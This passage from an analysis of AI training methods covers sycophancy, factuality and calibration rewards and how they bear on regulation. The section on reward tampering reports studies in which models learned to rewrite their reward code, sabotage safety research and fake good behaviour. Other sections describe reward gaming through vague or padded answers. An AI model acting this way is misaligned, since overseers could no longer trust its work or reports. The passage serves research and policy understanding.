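The method also worked less well on other small models. In three of the four, sycophancy on the true/false test rose by up to 3 points under the ordinary prompt, although all five models held out longer when the user pushed back repeatedly. When the researchers trained SmolLM3-3B on data in the style of Wei and colleagues, the share of changed answers fell to 1%, using about one-eightieth of the computation. The Truth Serum reward is therefore mainly of interest where there are no reliable answers to train on. It would also preserve a model's mistaken beliefs, as the researchers acknowledge.

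### Which accuracy moved

The table compares the two kinds of measurement. The tests differ, so only the changes within a row are informative.

| Training and model | Neutral questions | When the user suggests a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Random opinions, Flan-PaLM-540B | MMLU accuracy 73.1% → 72.8% | Usually accepted false sums → rejected nearly all |
| Consistency training, Gemma 3 27B | MMLU accuracy 81.4% → 82.3% | Avoided the user's answer 67.8% → 79.5% |
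| Consistency training, Gemini 2.5 Flash | MMLU accuracy 90.3% → 89.1% | Avoided the user's answer 86.0% → 89.2% |
| Truth Serum reward, SmolLM3-3B | Accuracy 97% → 95% | Accuracy 80% → 93% |

All three methods mainly changed how models behave under pressure. This suggests a more precise effect test than a rule against raising accuracy. Drafters could allow training that brings accuracy under pressure closer to neutral accuracy, as long as it does not raise neutral accuracy.

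Such a rule would need some tolerance. Activation-based consistency training raised Gemma 3 27B's neutral accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3%, although it uses only prompts. Irpan and colleagues suggest that it may help a model focus on relevant facts, or simply get it used to multiple-choice questions. A regulator would have to decide whether the 1.9-point gain was a side effect or a forbidden improvement. The ceiling also wouldn't stop a developer from shipping a much more dependable product, since real users often suggest wrong answers.

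### Resistance to good evidence

Users are sometimes right, and a model trained not to defer to them may reject their correct opinions too. The first method assigns users' opinions at random, so the model learns to give them no weight. Outside the training data, a linguistics professor's opinion about linguistics is some evidence. The filter limits the damage by using only claims the model already gets right, but the model may also learn to dismiss users' opinions on claims it gets wrong. The main sycophancy score in the Truth Serum experiments doesn't measure this problem, because it counts every changed answer as a failure, including a change from wrong to right.

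*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measures the two kinds of change separately. The researchers gave four open models questions on common misconceptions, obscure people and works, fact-checking and algebra. When a model answered correctly, the user replied with a wrong answer and "Are you sure?" The rate of unsupported yielding is the share of these correct answers that the model gave up. When a model answered wrongly, it received a reference note supporting the right answer. The rate of rational updating is the share of these wrong answers that the model corrected.

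Before any extra training, the models often gave up correct answers and often corrected wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B gave up 70.5% of its correct answers on average and corrected 60.7% of its wrong ones. All four models corrected fewer answers when the same note appeared as the user's own claim, so they already discounted evidence from users.

The researchers then trained each model to prefer keeping a correct answer under pressure. On the fact-checking questions, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 32.9 percentage points, but its updating fell by 53.7, so it had become less likely to change its answers in general. For three of the four models, the training reduced yielding on all four sets of questions but damaged updating on three of them. The fourth model, Qwen3-8B, had been the most resistant before training and yielded more often afterwards. Supervised training in the style of Wei and colleagues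 produced the same trade-off.

The damage is not inevitable. On questions about obscure people and works, Llama-3.1-8B's yielding fell by 41.9 points while its updating rose by 9.6.

Ma and colleagues also trained models on both behaviors together, using some examples in which the model should keep a correct answer and others in which it should accept good evidence. On the fact-checking questions, this reduced Llama-3.1-8B's yielding by 26.4 points and slightly improved its updating, so the model kept most of the resistance without becoming stubborn. However, in seven of the 16 combinations of model and question set, the two behaviors still did not improve together.

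One reason may be that the models use much of the same internal machinery for yielding and updating. On the misconception questions, between 32 and 45 of the 50 neurons most involved in yielding were also among the 50 most involved in updating. The researchers therefore explored steering, which adds a fixed vector to a model's activations while it runs and requires no retraining. They calculated one vector for yielding and one for updating, then removed the part each shared with the other. Of the 36 settings, 10 then improved updating without increasing yielding, up from 5. They tested this only on the misconception questions and call it preliminary.

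The models had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may separate the two behaviors better. The notes were also always accurate, so the experiment didn't test whether joint training makes a model more likely to accept a convincing reference that a user has invented.

Joint training makes a safety-only exemption harder to defend. Part of it teaches a model to correct its mistakes when it reads a relevant document, which is useful in any product that searches the web or a company's files. Even training against pressure alone changed the models' neutral accuracy, by between −8.5 and +7.8 points depending on the model and the questions. An exemption limited to resisting users would favor training against pressure alone, which leaves models stubborn. Broadening the exemption to include joint training, the better version, would also cover an ordinary improvement in capability.

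### Deference without pushback

A model can also let a false belief stand when nobody is pressing it to agree. In *Knowing but Not Correcting*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) presented models with 300 false claims, each first alone and then inside a routine task with an instruction that discouraged extra commentary. GPT-5.1 corrected 96.3% of the claims when they appeared alone and 10.0% inside a task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 went from 99.0% to 68.3%. Chen and colleagues distinguish this from sycophancy because the models were complying with a task rather than a user's opinion. Data built around stated opinions doesn't target this failure, which still misleads the person relying on the finished work.

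Memory features can also carry a user's mistake into later conversations. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson et al., 2026) simulated users who expressed a misguided moral view in one conversation and later asked a related question. GPT-5.2 switched from a correct answer to the user's preferred one 5.7% of the time when given the full earlier conversation. With Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short notes instead of the full text, it switched 41.2% of the time. The notes tended to keep the user's claim and drop the assistant's correction.

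Accurate notes were just as influential. When the user had been right, the memory systems led models to fix between 72% and 87% of their wrong answers on the moral questions, so teaching a model to ignore its notes would lose that benefit. Bensal and colleagues instead reduced the problem by storing the assistant's side of the conversation or a summary of the whole exchange. Neither change requires training the model, so a ban on AI-assisted training would still allow both.

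### Sycophancy and reward tampering

Developers who claim a safety purpose for this training can point to false beliefs and bad advice. They can also argue, more speculatively, that a model rewarded for pleasing people may go on to worse ways of gaming its reward. Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues tested this at Anthropic in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024). They trained a model on a series of tasks that it could exploit, starting with agreeing with users' political views and moving on to altering a checklist to make its work look complete. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its own reward. The model rewrote that code in 45 of 32,768 attempts, though it had not been trained to do so. Retraining it to behave well on the early tasks, including the sycophantic ones, made tampering rarer but did not eliminate it.

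That experiment used an artificial sequence of tasks that rewarded bad behavior at every stage, so we can't infer from it how often ordinary sycophancy leads to tampering. Anthropic's later paper, *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), used real coding tasks from the company's own training. A model that learned to cheat on them also began to sabotage safety research and fake good behavior. This strengthens the concern about rewarding models for cheating, but the model started by cheating on code, not by flattering users. Under a purpose test, a developer could reasonably cite both papers as a motive for training against sycophancy. If a regulator also demanded proof that the training prevents tampering, the best direct evidence would still be the partial reduction that Denison and colleagues found.

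## Fact-checking by AI judges as a training signal

Training against deference helps when a user pushes a model toward a mistake, but models also invent facts without that pressure. A model asked for a biography may write a fluent page that mixes real and invented details, so the developer learns little from grading the whole page right or wrong. Researchers therefore check each claim in an answer and train the model on the results. In one project, labeling 505 biographies cost about $2,000 and took professional fact-checkers about nine minutes per biography, whereas an AI judge can do the same work in seconds.

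### From four drafts to a ranking

*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) introduced the pipeline that later work adapts. The model first writes several answers to the same prompt, ten for biographies. GPT-3.5 splits each answer into single-fact claims, such as "Yo-Yo Ma plays the cello". A checking model then labels each claim as supported or unsupported, and the answer's score is the share of its claims that are supported. In every pair of answers, the higher-scoring one is marked as preferred, and the model trains on these pairs.

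Suppose a model writes four drafts of a chemist's biography, with these invented counts:

| Draft | Claims | Supported | Share supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 75% |
| B | 12 | 10 | 83% |
| C | 25 | 15 | 60% |
| D | 4 | 4 | 100% |

The ranking is D, B, A, C, which gives six pairs. Tian and colleagues trained on such pairs with direct preference optimization, a method that needs no separate preference model. For each pair it minimizes

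−ln σ( β × [ ln(p(preferred) / p₀(preferred)) − ln(p(rejected) / p₀(rejected)) ] )

Here p is the probability the model now gives a draft, p₀ is the probability it gave before this training, and σ is a function that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. A larger β keeps the model closer to its starting point. The quantity falls as the preferred draft becomes more likely relative to the rejected one.

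The example shows two problems. First, short answers score well, so draft D wins with only four facts even though draft A contains fifteen true claims. Second, because B beats A as a whole, training also makes B's two unsupported claims more likely. *Mask-DPO* (2025) addresses the second problem by training only on the correct sentences in preferred answers and the incorrect sentences in rejected ones. The first problem has proved harder to remove.

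### Wikipedia or the model's own confidence

Tian and colleagues compared two ways of scoring a claim. In the first, a small model trained for fact-checking compares the claim with the relevant Wikipedia article. The second uses no reference text. GPT-3.5 turns the claim into a question, such as "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?", and a model answers it 20 times. If 17 of the 20 answers agree, the claim scores 0.85.

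Only the Wikipedia check uses outside information about what is true. A model that gives the same wrong birthplace 17 times out of 20 also scores 0.85. The confidence method doesn't even require the claim to match the most common answer, because it measures only how consistently the model answers the question.

Before training on either signal, biographies written by Llama-2-7B, a small open model from Meta, contained an average of 12.2 correct claims and 5.2 wrong ones. Training on Wikipedia checks raised correct claims to 17.1 and cut wrong ones to 2.0. Training on confidence cut wrong claims to 2.1, but correct claims also fell, to 11.3. The confidence scores came from the older Llama-1-7B, not from Llama-2-7B itself. Training on confidence was also less reliable for medical questions, where it slightly increased the number of wrong claims Llama-1 made.

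Tian and colleagues also compared the Wikipedia-trained model with Llama-2-Chat, which Meta had trained on human preferences. The Wikipedia-trained model's share of wrong claims was 58% lower in biographies and 40% lower in medical answers. When they applied the method to Llama-2-Chat itself, the gains were smaller. Wrong claims fell from 6.4 to 4.1 per biography, but only from 5.5 to 5.3 per medical answer. Developers would normally start from a finished chat model, so these smaller gains may be a better guide to what they could expect.

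Paid human evaluators using Wikipedia rated 58% of Llama-1's biographical claims correct before training on Wikipedia checks and 85% afterwards, so the improvement was not just an artifact of the automatic checker. The trained models wrote in a plainer, less conversational style. Tian and colleagues tested only biographies and medical questions, not whether the training affected mathematics, coding or instruction following.

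The extra correct claims probably come from knowledge the model already had. The researchers trained it on biographies of 296 people and tested it on 59 others, so it could not have learned facts about the test subjects from the training comparisons. It must have become better at choosing which of its existing beliefs to write down. The judge also gave it very little information, since a ranking of ten drafts for each of 296 people fits in less than a kilobyte, which is shorter than many single biographies.

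This result makes a ban harder to draft. Scoring a model by its own confidence is closer to what people mean by self-improvement, yet it added no correct claims to Llama-2's biographies. Checking claims against Wikipedia, an outside source, made the biographies more informative. A rule against self-grading would forbid the first method and might allow the second, although the second improved the product more.

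### Rewards for detail and relevance

Direct preference optimization uses drafts collected before training starts. Online reinforcement learning scores new answers as the model changes, which lets the judge's feedback address the model's current mistakes but also gives the model more chances to exploit the judge. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, used online reinforcement learning at Meta, partly because models trained to reason through mathematics and code had become less factual. DeepSeek-R1's hallucination rate on six tests of long answers was about 10 percentage points higher than that of DeepSeek-V3, its non-reasoning counterpart.

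Their reward has three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ × log(1 + F) + μ × (1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The first part rewards factual precision, the second rewards detail, and the third rewards relevance. A malformed answer gets −1. The researchers used Llama-3.3-70B, a much larger model than the one in training, to extract the claims and check them against Google results. They cut the time for this from two minutes per answer to less than five seconds. The original model judged relevance.

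In the main version, λ was 0 and μ was 0.1. Suppose the relevance judge prefers drafts A and B to the original model's answer. The rewards are then 0.87 for B, 0.81 for A, 0.80 for D and 0.58 for C, so the four-fact draft no longer has the highest reward. The training algorithm makes drafts with rewards above the average of the four more likely.

Chen and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B on 7,000 questions written by another model, using 3,000 of them for an initial round of imitation. Across the six tests, supported claims rose from 23.5 to 29.0 per answer and unsupported claims fell from 22.1 to 10.8. GPT-4o, judging helpfulness, preferred the trained model's answers over the original model's in 54.4% of comparisons. Chen and colleagues did not report tests of mathematics or coding.

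One pair of answers, about Bellevue Hospital in New York, suggests where the gains came from. The original model's answer included the false claim that the philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine had worked there as a psychiatrist. The trained model's answer left out such details but added the hospital's street address, which Chen and colleagues believe the original model had already learned.

Without the relevance part of the reward, the model learned to pad its answers. Asked who Leon Wildes was, an early version replied that he was an immigration attorney and then recited facts about immigration law. Rewarding precision alone produced 30.0 supported claims per answer, but GPT-4o preferred those answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding a small reward for detail raised supported claims to 38.3, an improvement by the usual measures of factuality, but lowered the preference rate to 36.9%.

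### All or nothing

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* uses a simpler reward. The judge, Qwen3-32B, checks the whole answer against retrieved web pages for contradictions. The reward is 1 if the judge finds none and 0 otherwise. In the invented example, if the web pages contradict every unsupported claim, draft D gets 1 and the other three get 0.

This training signal seems to encourage very short answers, and the model gave brief, uninformative ones when the researchers penalized it too weakly for moving away from its starting point. With a suitable penalty, the answers became shorter without losing much content. The number of claims in Qwen3-8B's biographies fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct claims fell only from 8.8 to 8.6. The training had removed about three-quarters of the wrong claims.

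The researchers also ran ten tests of other skills, which provide the best evidence on side effects. The average score rose from 61.6 to 62.2. Scores rose from 92.8 to 93.4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 83.5 to 86.1 on the coding test HumanEval. The score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 87.2 to 85.2. However, the researchers stopped training whenever a version lost more than 10% on any skills test, so their procedure ruled out large losses in advance. When the model had to guess instead of declining to answer, its accuracy on factual questions was almost unchanged, so the training seems to have added hardly any knowledge.

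For comparison, they trained the same model with VeriScore, the claim-by-claim measure that Meta had built on, as the reward. The model's mathematics and coding scores barely changed, but its score on AlpacaEval, where an AI judge compares general answers, fell from 54.7 to 42.2. They describe the reward only as VeriScore, so it apparently left out the relevance part of Meta's reward. If so, the drop is consistent with what Chen and colleagues found when they removed that part.

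### Successors and reruns in 2026

Newer methods let a model consider doubtful material without putting it in the answer. In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) split a model's reasoning into steps, checked the claims in each step against search results and marked each step reliable or unreliable. GPT-5 then rewrote the final answer to remove or soften whatever depended on unreliable steps. The model learned to produce both the labels and the rewritten answer.

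Luo and colleagues report a score that combines precision with the number of supported claims, up to a limit. Its average over five tests rose from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 65.6 to 69.1 for Qwen3-8B. A further stage, in which Qwen3-8B learned from a larger model, raised its score to 70.6. The final answers of the Qwen3 models became 56% to 63% shorter. The combined score can rise even when a model makes fewer correct claims, so these gains don't show whether the models gave readers more correct information. Luo and colleagues also found gains on factual questions and in open-ended chat, but their main experiments included no mathematics or coding tests.

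They also reran the earlier rewards, with mixed results. The binary reward raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 61.5 to 68.1 but left Qwen3-8B at 65.8, almost where it had started. This is hard to reconcile with *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills*, where training removed most of the same Qwen model's wrong claims and kept the correct ones, which should have raised the combined score noticeably. Differences in the training questions or settings may explain the discrepancy.

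Amatya, Setty and colleagues published a more skeptical test, *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, in October 2026. They rebuilt five methods, including Meta's, and could not fully reproduce the published results of any of them. They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with each method. On four common tests, the only significant gains over the original model were a small one for Meta's method and a misleading one for a method called FAITH. FAITH had the highest precision on biographies because its answers had shrunk to an average of 0.4 supported claims.

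The rerun does not refute Meta's result, because Amatya and colleagues used a tenth of Meta's training steps, adjusted only a small set of added weights instead of the whole model, and trained only once with each method. But their results show that the gains depend on details that a published description may leave out. The table lists the rerun alongside the original results, though the tests and checkers differ between rows.

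| Training and test | Correct claims per answer | Wrong or unsupported claims | Other skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia checks, Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 → 17.1 | 5.2 → 2.0 | Not tested |
| Model confidence, Llama-2-7B, biographies | 12.2 → 11.3 | 5.2 → 2.1 | Not tested |
| Meta's reward, Llama-3.1-8B, six tests | 23.5 → 29.0 | 22.1 → 10.8 | Preferred to original 54.4% of the time |
| Binary reward, Qwen3-8B, biographies | 8.8 → 8.6 | 21.2 → 5.0 | Average of ten tests 61.6 → 62.2 |
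| Meta's reward, short rerun, Llama-3.1-8B, biographies | 12.0 → 10.1 | 15.6 → 15.3 | Accuracy on TruthfulQA 41.6% → 23.1% |

An effect test that forbids increasing the number of correct claims would block the first and third kinds of training and allow the second and fourth. A developer could not be sure beforehand whether its training would pass, because the same reward increased the number of correct claims in one laboratory and reduced it in another.

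Reinforcement learning can also raise accuracy on short questions by improving recall. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) rewards a model for recalling a fact directly, with an AI judge deciding whether the answer means the same as the correct one. This produced substantial gains on held-out questions. It had little effect on facts the model already recalled easily, and it failed where the model almost never answered correctly, because there were hardly any correct answers to reward. The training therefore elicits knowledge that the model already has but rarely uses.

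### How the judges fail

An AI judge can miss the same errors as the model it grades. Scoring a model by its own confidence is the extreme case, because the model can be as confident in a mistake as in a fact. Giving the judge documents helps, but *MARCH* (2026) warns of confirmation bias when the judge reads them together with the answer it is checking. Its remedy is to withhold some of this information from the judge.

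Judges also reject some true claims. Amatya and colleagues had two people label 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where the two people agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. A claim with no support in the search results gets the same label as a false one, so a model trained on these labels may learn to omit true facts that are hard to find online. Checking biographies against Wikipedia instead of the web also lowered measured precision by about 20 points for the methods that produced long answers, a larger change than any of the training methods had produced.

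A model can also satisfy a fact-checker by giving vague answers. "She made important contributions to chemistry" is nearly impossible to refute but tells the reader very little. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* found that a model trained on VeriScore drifted toward high-level statements like this. When the researchers penalized only contradicted claims and ignored unsupported ones, the model added true statements that were less relevant to the question.

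The relevance part of Meta's reward was meant to prevent this, but Amatya and colleagues found that it contributed little to the total reward in their rerun. The reward rose with the number of true but irrelevant claims, and 36% of the model's biographies contained at least one such claim. Other methods that produced long answers had similar or higher shares. The rerun therefore shows that the reward favors filler, but it doesn't show that the model learned to produce more of it.

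Training a model on an AI judge's scores for overall quality can make it less factual. When *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* rewarded Qwen3-8B with an AI judge's overall score out of ten, the share of wrong claims in the model's long answers rose from 61.9% to 65.4%. In one example, correcting a factual error raised the judge's score by only 0.1. A regulator therefore couldn't conclude that training promotes honesty just because it uses an AI judge, and would have to check what the judge rewards.

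A stronger judge may also pass its own knowledge to the student, which matters for a safety-only exemption. How much it can pass depends on what the student receives. A binary reward carries at most one bit per answer and can only select among statements the student has already produced. In Luo and colleagues' method, GPT-5 writes the text that the student imitates. They instructed GPT-5 to add nothing. GPT-5 also checked 1,000 rewritten answers and found 96% fully supported by the student's own reasoning and answer, but the other 4% may have contained something new.

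In Luo and colleagues' later stage, the larger model can pass much more information to the smaller one, because it supplies probabilities for every word as the smaller one writes. This stage raised Qwen3-4B's score from 63.2 to 66.1, and they attribute the gain to better judgment about which steps to trust. But the larger model also knows more facts, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations. Drafters who want to permit honesty training without permitting knowledge transfer could allow AI judges to return scores but not text or word-by-word targets. Such a rule would be easier to check than a developer's purpose, but it would exclude Luo and colleagues' method, which is one of the stronger ones.

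Developers may eventually stop using a separate judge. *Features as Rewards* (2026) trains probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to detect likely hallucinations. It then uses their output as the reward, including for answers in which the model retracts or corrects a mistake. This removes the need for an external judge. A ban on AI feedback would therefore have to specify whether a probe counts as an AI system.

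### Hallucination rates of released models

Developers check the factual accuracy of finished models with AI graders, much as researchers do in training. According to Aigazine's summary of the GPT-5.2 system card, OpenAI tested the GPT-5 series on thousands of prompts that resembled real ChatGPT conversations, using an AI grader with web access. GPT-5 Thinking, the version that reasons before answering, made incorrect claims roughly 1.1% of the time, and 7.3% of its responses contained at least one major error. For GPT-5.2 Thinking, from December 2025, the figures were 0.8% and 5.8%.

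The two measures differ partly because a long answer has more chances to contain an error. If an answer makes seven independent claims and each has a 1.1% chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error is about 7%. A company can therefore report the same model's error rate as about one in ninety claims or one in fourteen answers.

A blog post, *GPT‑5.2* (2025), repeats another set of OpenAI hallucination rates from Mashable: 16.8% for GPT-5 Thinking, 12.7% for GPT-5.1 Thinking and 10.9% for GPT-5.2 Thinking. The last figure falls when the model can browse the web. Whether GPT-5.1 hallucinated less than GPT-5 depends on the measure. It did by these figures, but by the measures that Aigazine reports it hallucinated more, with incorrect claims 1.5% of the time and a major error in 8.8% of responses.

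These rates don't carry over to newer models. OpenAI released its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) in September, and the company's evaluations of that model include an internal hallucination benchmark. Stanford researchers Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy told Fortune (2026) that the card does not always properly explain how OpenAI ran its evaluations. Outsiders need that explanation to interpret a score from a private benchmark, because the choice of judge and evidence can change the result so much.

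Anthropic reports how often its models decline to answer as well as how often they are wrong. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April, covers a test of factual knowledge in several languages. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online guide to the card, the model answered 12.1% of the questions incorrectly and said it was unsure on 55.2%. If its remaining answers were correct, it was wrong on about 27% of the questions it attempted. It also rejected false premises 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 improved markedly on both hallucination and sycophancy. These figures do not apply to Anthropic's newer models, which include Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

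The most widely reported figures for Google's models measure accuracy. FACTS, a set of factuality tests, averages the scores of several AI judges to limit the bias of any one of them. The Decoder reported that Gemini 3 Pro, from November 2025, scored 76.4% on questions it had to answer from memory and 83.8% with a search tool. GPT-5 scored 55.8% and 77.7%. CCStartup notes that Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer significantly less often than GPT-5, so its lead in accuracy doesn't establish that it hallucinated less. Gemini 3 Pro is also no longer Google's newest model. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists a card for Gemini 4 Argon, updated in October 2026.

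The companies also classify factuality differently. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card covers hallucination as a safety challenge, alongside sycophancy. Anthropic's summary of Claude Sonnet 5 reports hallucination with self-initiated risky behavior and resistance to misuse, which places it with safety and alignment. Google's card for Gemini 3 Pro mentions hallucination once, under "Known Limitations". Under a purpose test, Google would therefore have less to cite for its model than OpenAI or Anthropic would for theirs, even if all three models had been trained the same way.

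## Rewards for stating confidence accurately and for declining to answer

Short questions usually come with an answer key, so the answers don't have to be checked claim by claim, as a biography does. The developer still has to decide how many points to give for a wrong answer, for "I don't know", and for an answer with a stated confidence. These choices largely determine whether the model learns to bluff.

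### The threshold rule

Right-or-wrong grading gives no credit for "I don't know", so it rewards a blind guess over admitting ignorance, as the birthday example showed. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under this grading, however uncertain the model is. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined use it. Developers choose between versions of a model using such scores, so a method that reduces bluffing can appear to make the model worse.

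Their remedy is to choose a confidence threshold t and state it in the question. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. An answer with probability p of being right has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The expected score for answering is above zero when p(1 − t) > (1 − p)t, which simplifies to p > t. A model should therefore answer only when its chance of being right, p, exceeds the threshold, t.

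At a confidence threshold of t = 0.75, the penalty for a wrong answer is 3 points. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2.) If a model's confidence is 80%, its expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = +0.2 points, so it should answer. At 70%, the expected score is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so it should decline. The penalty is 1 point at a threshold of 0.5 and 9 points at 0.9. At a threshold of zero there is no penalty, as in ordinary grading.

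The rule changes the ranking of the two OpenAI models that Kalai and colleagues compared on SimpleQA. The newer model was slightly less accurate (22% against 24%) but made far fewer errors (26% against 75%), so it scores higher once the penalty for an error exceeds about 0.04 points. With a penalty of 3, the older model would score −201 on a hundred questions and the newer one −56. A model that declined every question would score zero, which is better than both. However, OpenAI had not told either model about a penalty, so there was no reason for either to decline every question.

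In a later version of the paper, published in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) gave SimpleQA questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 with the scoring rule, including the penalty, written into each prompt. The models declined more often as the threshold rose, but not often enough, and all four scored below zero at penalties of 3 and 9.

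The researchers then tried a correction that requires no training. The model answers twice, judges whether its two answers agree, and declines if they don't. When the prompt did not mention a scoring rule, this reduced errors but also accuracy, so a developer who watched only accuracy would reject it. When the prompt stated the rule, the correction improved the score at every threshold, including zero, where the model chose the better of its two answers instead of declining.

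Stating the rule also made OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, which had declined so many questions, more accurate than the older o4-mini. The ordinary test had therefore understated what GPT-5-mini could do. This is a problem for an effect test that forbids raising accuracy, because the newer model passes or fails depending on the instructions. A developer could hide a gain in knowledge by also training the model to decline more often. To prevent this, a regulator would have to measure accuracy while instructing the model to make its best guess.

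### A reward for accurate confidence

The threshold rule treats an answer the model is 76% sure of like one it is 99% sure of. Asking the model for a number preserves the difference. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, call their method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards, or RLCR. The model reasons about a question, answers it, writes an analysis of what might be wrong, and states a confidence q between 0 and 1. If o is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

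reward = o − (q − o)²

The first term rewards accuracy. The second is a penalty for miscalibration known as the Brier score, which forecasters have long used. A model that is right with probability p receives 1 − (1 − q)² when it is right and −q² when it is wrong, so its expected reward is

p × [1 − (1 − q)²] − (1 − p) × q² = 2pq − q² = p² − (q − p)²

The last form shows that expected reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². If a model has a 70% chance of being right, its expected reward is 0.49 for saying 70%, 0.40 for saying 100%, and 0.45 for saying 50%. Because p² rises with p, the model also does best to choose the answer most likely to be right. For an answer with an 80% chance of being right, saying 80% would give an expected reward of 0.64.

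The calibration term doesn't work on its own. Without the accuracy term, the expected reward is

−p(1 − p) − (q − p)²

An honest answer given with 70% confidence now earns −0.21. A model can avoid this loss by giving an answer it knows is wrong and stating zero confidence in it. Then p and q are both 0, so the reward is 0, the highest possible. For example, if asked for the capital of Australia, the model could reply "Paris, 0% confident". With the accuracy term restored, that reply still earns 0, but the honest answer earns 0.49.

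Damani and colleagues took a model already trained for accuracy and trained it further on the calibration term alone. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, and its accuracy fell to 0% while its calibration became perfect. When the reward applies to the whole response, the honesty reward therefore depends on the accuracy term, and a developer could not satisfy a sole-purpose test by simply deleting that term.

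The choice of calibration term also matters. The logarithmic score, a common alternative to the Brier score, has no limit on its penalty for confident errors. If it replaces the Brier score in this reward, a sincere answer needs about a 65% chance of being right to score higher than a deliberately wrong one. The researchers tested this with a game in which the model saw up to five draws from five options and guessed the next. The version with the logarithmic score almost always gave an invalid answer with zero confidence, while the Brier version kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not fall back on invalid answers for ordinary factual questions, but it was slightly less accurate than the Brier version.

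### Calibration and accuracy after RLCR

For the main experiments, Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, in two runs. One used 20,000 HotpotQA questions, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of the necessary paragraphs from two-thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. The other run used 15,000 mathematics problems.

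The table compares RLCR with ordinary training that rewards only right answers. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and the share of right answers, across ten groups of answers sorted by stated confidence. An error of 0.37 means an average gap of 37 percentage points.

| Training | Accuracy, same subject | Calibration error, same subject | Accuracy, other tests | Calibration error, other tests |
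|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (HotpotQA run) | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Accuracy reward on HotpotQA | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| RLCR on HotpotQA | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| None (mathematics run) | 56.1% | 0.39 | 47.8% | 0.45 |
| Accuracy reward on mathematics | 72.9% | 0.26 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| RLCR on mathematics | 72.7% | 0.10 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

On the training subject, RLCR was about as accurate as ordinary training and much better calibrated. On other tests, ordinary training made calibration worse than in the original model, whereas RLCR cut the calibration error by nearly half, to 0.21, which is still large. RLCR's accuracy on those tests was 2.3 points above ordinary training in one run and 1.6 below in the other. Damani and colleagues also found that the model could still be highly confident in several contradictory answers to the same question.

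An effect test needs a specified baseline, because RLCR's effect on accuracy depends on the comparison. On HotpotQA, RLCR raised accuracy by 22 points over the original model but lowered it by about 1 point relative to ordinary training. Nearly all of the gain seems to come from the accuracy term, which ordinary training also uses. A developer could therefore argue that it would have done the accuracy training anyway and that RLCR added only calibration, while a regulator could reply that the rule forbids the whole 22-point gain.

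Training the answer and the confidence separately would partly avoid the dispute. In one version, Damani and colleagues started from the accuracy-trained model and applied the calibration reward only to the analysis and the stated confidence. Accuracy on HotpotQA stayed at 62.0%, and calibration error was 0.08, worse than RLCR's 0.03 but far better than the starting model's 0.37. On other tests, accuracy was 52.8% and calibration error was 0.25. They also trained a second model to estimate how likely the first model's answers were to be right. Its calibration error was 0.07 on HotpotQA and 0.24 on the other tests. This method can't change the answers, but it requires running two models.

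Either approach is easier to defend as safety-only than RLCR itself, but the model ends up somewhat less well calibrated. Researchers disagree about how much calibration has to be lost. Damani and colleagues suspect that training for accuracy and calibration together helps both. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) describes a method called DCPO, whose developers found that the two goals conflict, so they train the reasoning and the stated confidence separately.

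Even pure calibration training can lead to more correct answers when someone uses the model's stated confidence to choose among them. Damani and colleagues had the RLCR model answer each question several times, then took a vote, weighting each answer by its stated confidence. This was more accurate than a plain majority vote. An exemption for calibration training would therefore also give developers a better way to improve accuracy with extra computing power, without further training.

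### Rewarding "I don't know"

When a model states its confidence, the user still sees its wrong answers. A model trained to decline can withhold them. *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2025), a project involving Meta, gave +1 for a right answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer, which is the threshold rule with t set at 0.5.

As with Meta's factuality reward, the algorithm reinforces answers that score above the average for their group. Suppose the model writes eight answers to a question, of which two are right, five are wrong and one is "I don't know". The average reward is −3/8, so declining, which scores 0, is above average and becomes more common. If five were right and two wrong, the average would be +3/8 and declining would become rarer. A binary reward gives −1 to everything except a right answer, so it scores "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer, and the model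 soon stops saying it.

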